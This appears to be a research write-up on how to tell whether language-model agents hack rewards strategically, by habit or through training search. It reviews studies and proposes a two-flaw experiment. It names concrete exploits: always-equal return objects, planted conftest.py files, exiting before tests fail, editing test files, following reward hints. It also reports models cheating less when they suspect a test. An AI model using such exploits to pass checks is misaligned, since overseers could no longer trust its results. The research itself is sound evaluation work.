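Researchers can test whether an agent acts for the payoff by keeping the opportunity the same and changing only the reward for taking it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* does this in a very small setting. A user asks for an odd or an even number, while a hint elsewhere in the prompt suggests that the other kind is rewarded. Late in the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, the model often followed the hint.

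The model also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not those labelled "cost" or "loss". This rules out a habit of following any conspicuous hint. A habit tied to words such as "reward" is still possible, though it would have to be flexible. The model even decoded and acted on a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested a situation closer to a harness with several flaws. During training, a model learned three ways to exploit a scorer: returning an object that counts as equal to any answer, adding a `conftest.py` file, and ending the program before the tests can fail. The researchers then blocked two of the three without telling the model and continued training.

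After 60 more training steps, the exploit that was still rewarded appeared in about 50% to 60% of solutions, depending on which exploit it was, and made up 85% to 91% of all hacks. The model's behaviour therefore followed the reward, but the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted which exploit would be rewarded. Training rewarded that exploit and not the others, so search through weight updates would have produced the same result.

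The paper also reports that hacking fell to 3% when a reliable scorer replaced the flawed one for 80 steps. After the flawed scorer returned, hacking passed 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A model may therefore retain an exploit that it stops using when the reward is removed. To separate strategy from training, researchers would have to change the reward while keeping the weights fixed.

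### Changing what a model believes about the scorer

Telling an agent something false about the scorer changes the payoff it expects without changing the actual payoff. The agents in the July 2026 incident spent days working around a check that did not exist, but nobody had planted that belief, and there was no comparison group of agents without it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The documents numbered in the thousands. In one set, the scorer rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it.

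The opposing preferences matter because, if the documents had described only the scorer's preference, the model might have inferred that everyone else shared it. A change in its behaviour could then have been an attempt to please the user.

Both copies were then given a task they could complete only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. A late version of o3, without safety training, broke the promise in 87% of runs if it had learned that the scorer rewarded completion, and in 9% if it had learned that the scorer rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. By the late stage of training, o3's choice depended heavily on what it had learned the scorer rewarded. Neither a fixed habit nor search without a model of the scorer would explain this.

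Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to pass coding tasks and that had learned to edit the test files. They measured how often each model used one of two harmless ways of writing a list in Python. For GPT-OSS-120b, opposing beliefs about the scorer changed this rate by 33 percentage points before the coding training and 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the effect grew only from 2 points to 15.

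The documents never mentioned test files, so these models had learned more than how to make a particular edit. But the experiment measured their coding style, not whether they would stop editing test files if they believed the edits no longer counted. A model could adapt its coding style to suit the scorer and still edit `test.py` out of habit.

Fine-tuning may change more than the intended belief, and models sometimes failed to recall the planted information during complex tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. If another model showed no effect, it would be unclear whether that model ignored the scorer or had never absorbed the belief.

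### Hiding the scorer and other untested changes

Agents can find exploits without reading the scorer's source code. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks in which three models were told to exploit the harness but had no access to that code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. The audit had no matching runs with access to the code, so we can't tell how much access would have helped.

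*ImpossibleBench* examined how cheating changes with access to the tests and with feedback between attempts. It is hard to infer the agents' strategy from either result. Hiding a test file prevents the agent from both reading and editing it, so either restriction could explain a drop in cheating. Researchers could instead let the agent edit the file while hiding the separate code that scores its output.

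*Reward Hacking Benchmark* closed some flaws in its harness and left others open. The remaining flaws were not chosen to be unfamiliar to the agents, so the experiment did not test whether agents that lose their usual exploit will find a new one.

Four of the changes in the opening table seem to have no published test on harness exploits by a finished model, whose weights no longer change:

- keeping a flaw but removing its payoff
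- planting two equally reachable flaws, only one of which pays
- closing the usual flaw and leaving an unfamiliar one
- planting false information about the scorer

The experiments on beliefs and payoffs come close, but they either measured other behaviour or kept training the model.

### A design with two flaws

A single experiment could cover the first two of these changes. Suppose the `median` folder contains two test files, `test.py` and `checks.py`. The agent can edit both equally easily, and the same line makes either one report a perfect result. A script that the agent can read, `score.py`, determines which results count. One test in each file expects a wrong answer, so an honest solution cannot pass. This should produce enough exploits to study.

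The researcher prepares four versions of `score.py`, in which both files count, only `test.py` counts, only `checks.py` counts, or neither counts. The last version scores the solution with a private copy of the tests. Each version gets 250 runs, 1,000 in total. Every run uses the same model and starts in a fresh environment. The agent can run the scorer as often as it likes before submitting.

Suppose that when both files count, 40% of agents edit at least one, and 80% of those start with `test.py` because its name is more familiar. The table shows plausible results for the other versions. Except in the first row, the percentages include only runs with an edit.

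| Measurement | Search | Strategy | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any edit, when neither file counts | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| First edit to `test.py`, when only `test.py` counts | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| First edit to `test.py`, when only `checks.py` counts | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Last edit to `test.py`, when only `test.py` counts | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Last edit to `test.py`, when only `checks.py` counts | 10% | 5% | 80% |

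The agent's first edit distinguishes strategy from search and habit. Changing which file counts toward the score shifts a strategic agent's first choice by 85 percentage points, while search and habit predict no difference. The last edit separates search from habit, because a searching agent moves to the file that raises the score and an agent acting from habit does not. A preference for the name `test.py` cannot produce either difference, since it stays the same whichever file counts.

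With about 100 runs containing an edit in each version, the standard error of the first difference under search or habit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.057.$$

By chance alone, the difference would therefore fall within about 11 points of zero in 95% of experiments. If only a fifth of the exploiting runs were strategic, the expected difference would be 17 points, and the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it. If the model exploited the folder in 4% of runs instead of 40%, the researcher would need ten times as many runs for the same precision.

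Some strategists may edit a file before opening `score.py`, and their first edit would then look like a guess, so the harness should log when the agent opens the script. Until then, all four versions look the same to the agent, so its decision to open the script cannot depend on which files count. Restricting the comparison to agents that read the script before their first edit therefore does not bias the comparison.

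The number of failed probes before the first success offers another check, but two files leave little room for failure. An agent that tries them in random order, without repeats, makes half a failed edit on average. With eight files, only one of which counts, the average is

$$\frac{0 + 1 + \dots + 7}{8} = 3.5,$$

while an agent that has understood `score.py` should rarely fail at all. An agent acting from habit may succeed at once if its usual file counts and otherwise repeat the same edit without success.

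*BenchShield* reports that ordinary logs almost never establish whether an attempt reached the reward, so for this count the harness would have to save the folder after every edit and calculate the score the agent would have received at that point. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that reports of reward hacking also state whether the agent could inspect the scoring code, how many independent runs there were, and whether the behaviour continued after the flaw was fixed.

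### Capability, familiarity and awareness of being tested

An agent that acts strategically but misunderstands `score.py` may edit the wrong file every time and appear to be acting from habit. Researchers can check for this by asking the same model, in separate runs, which file affects the score. If it nearly always answers correctly but still edits `test.py`, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

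An agent that explores poorly can also look habitual. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), LLM agents chose between two partners over 50 rounds. They often committed to one within the first few rounds and never reconsidered, even when it was the worse one. An agent in the two-flaw experiment might similarly keep its first edit because it explores poorly rather than because training reinforced that edit. A control task with two permitted methods, only one of which works, would show how readily the model switches when no exploit is involved.

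Familiarity creates the opposite error, because training may have reinforced a routine of opening the scoring script and editing whatever file it names. In this design, that routine would look the same as a strategy. The researcher can make the routine less useful by changing how the agent learns which file affects the score, for example through a table in one version and a described calculation in another. An agent with a flexible strategy should handle both versions, while one following a narrow routine should fail when the format changes.

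Researchers who train their own models can control familiarity directly, as Khalifa and colleagues did by removing the cheating examples. Mere exposure to the subject may also matter. Anthropic prepared two sets of training documents that used words about reward hacking with similar frequency, one describing a model prone to reward hacking and the other a model opposed to it. Comparing models trained on such sets can help separate the effect of the documents' claims from the effect of their vocabulary.

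An agent that suspects it is being tested may avoid an exploit it would otherwise use. Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs through training partly for this reason. When they stated the scorer's preference in the prompt, models sometimes identified it as a trap and chose the other option. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 also cheated much less when it was told in the prompt that the environment was a benchmark.

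Random assignment deals with part of this problem. Suspicion raised by the folder itself affects all four versions equally, so it reduces the number of exploits but cannot make the first edit follow the payoff. Suspicion raised by `score.py` is harder to control. A script that ignores two editable test files may look like a trap, and an agent might leave both alone because it fears being caught rather than because it expects no gain. The researcher could make that version less conspicuous by giving the private copy an ordinary purpose, such as running the same tests on a clean machine.
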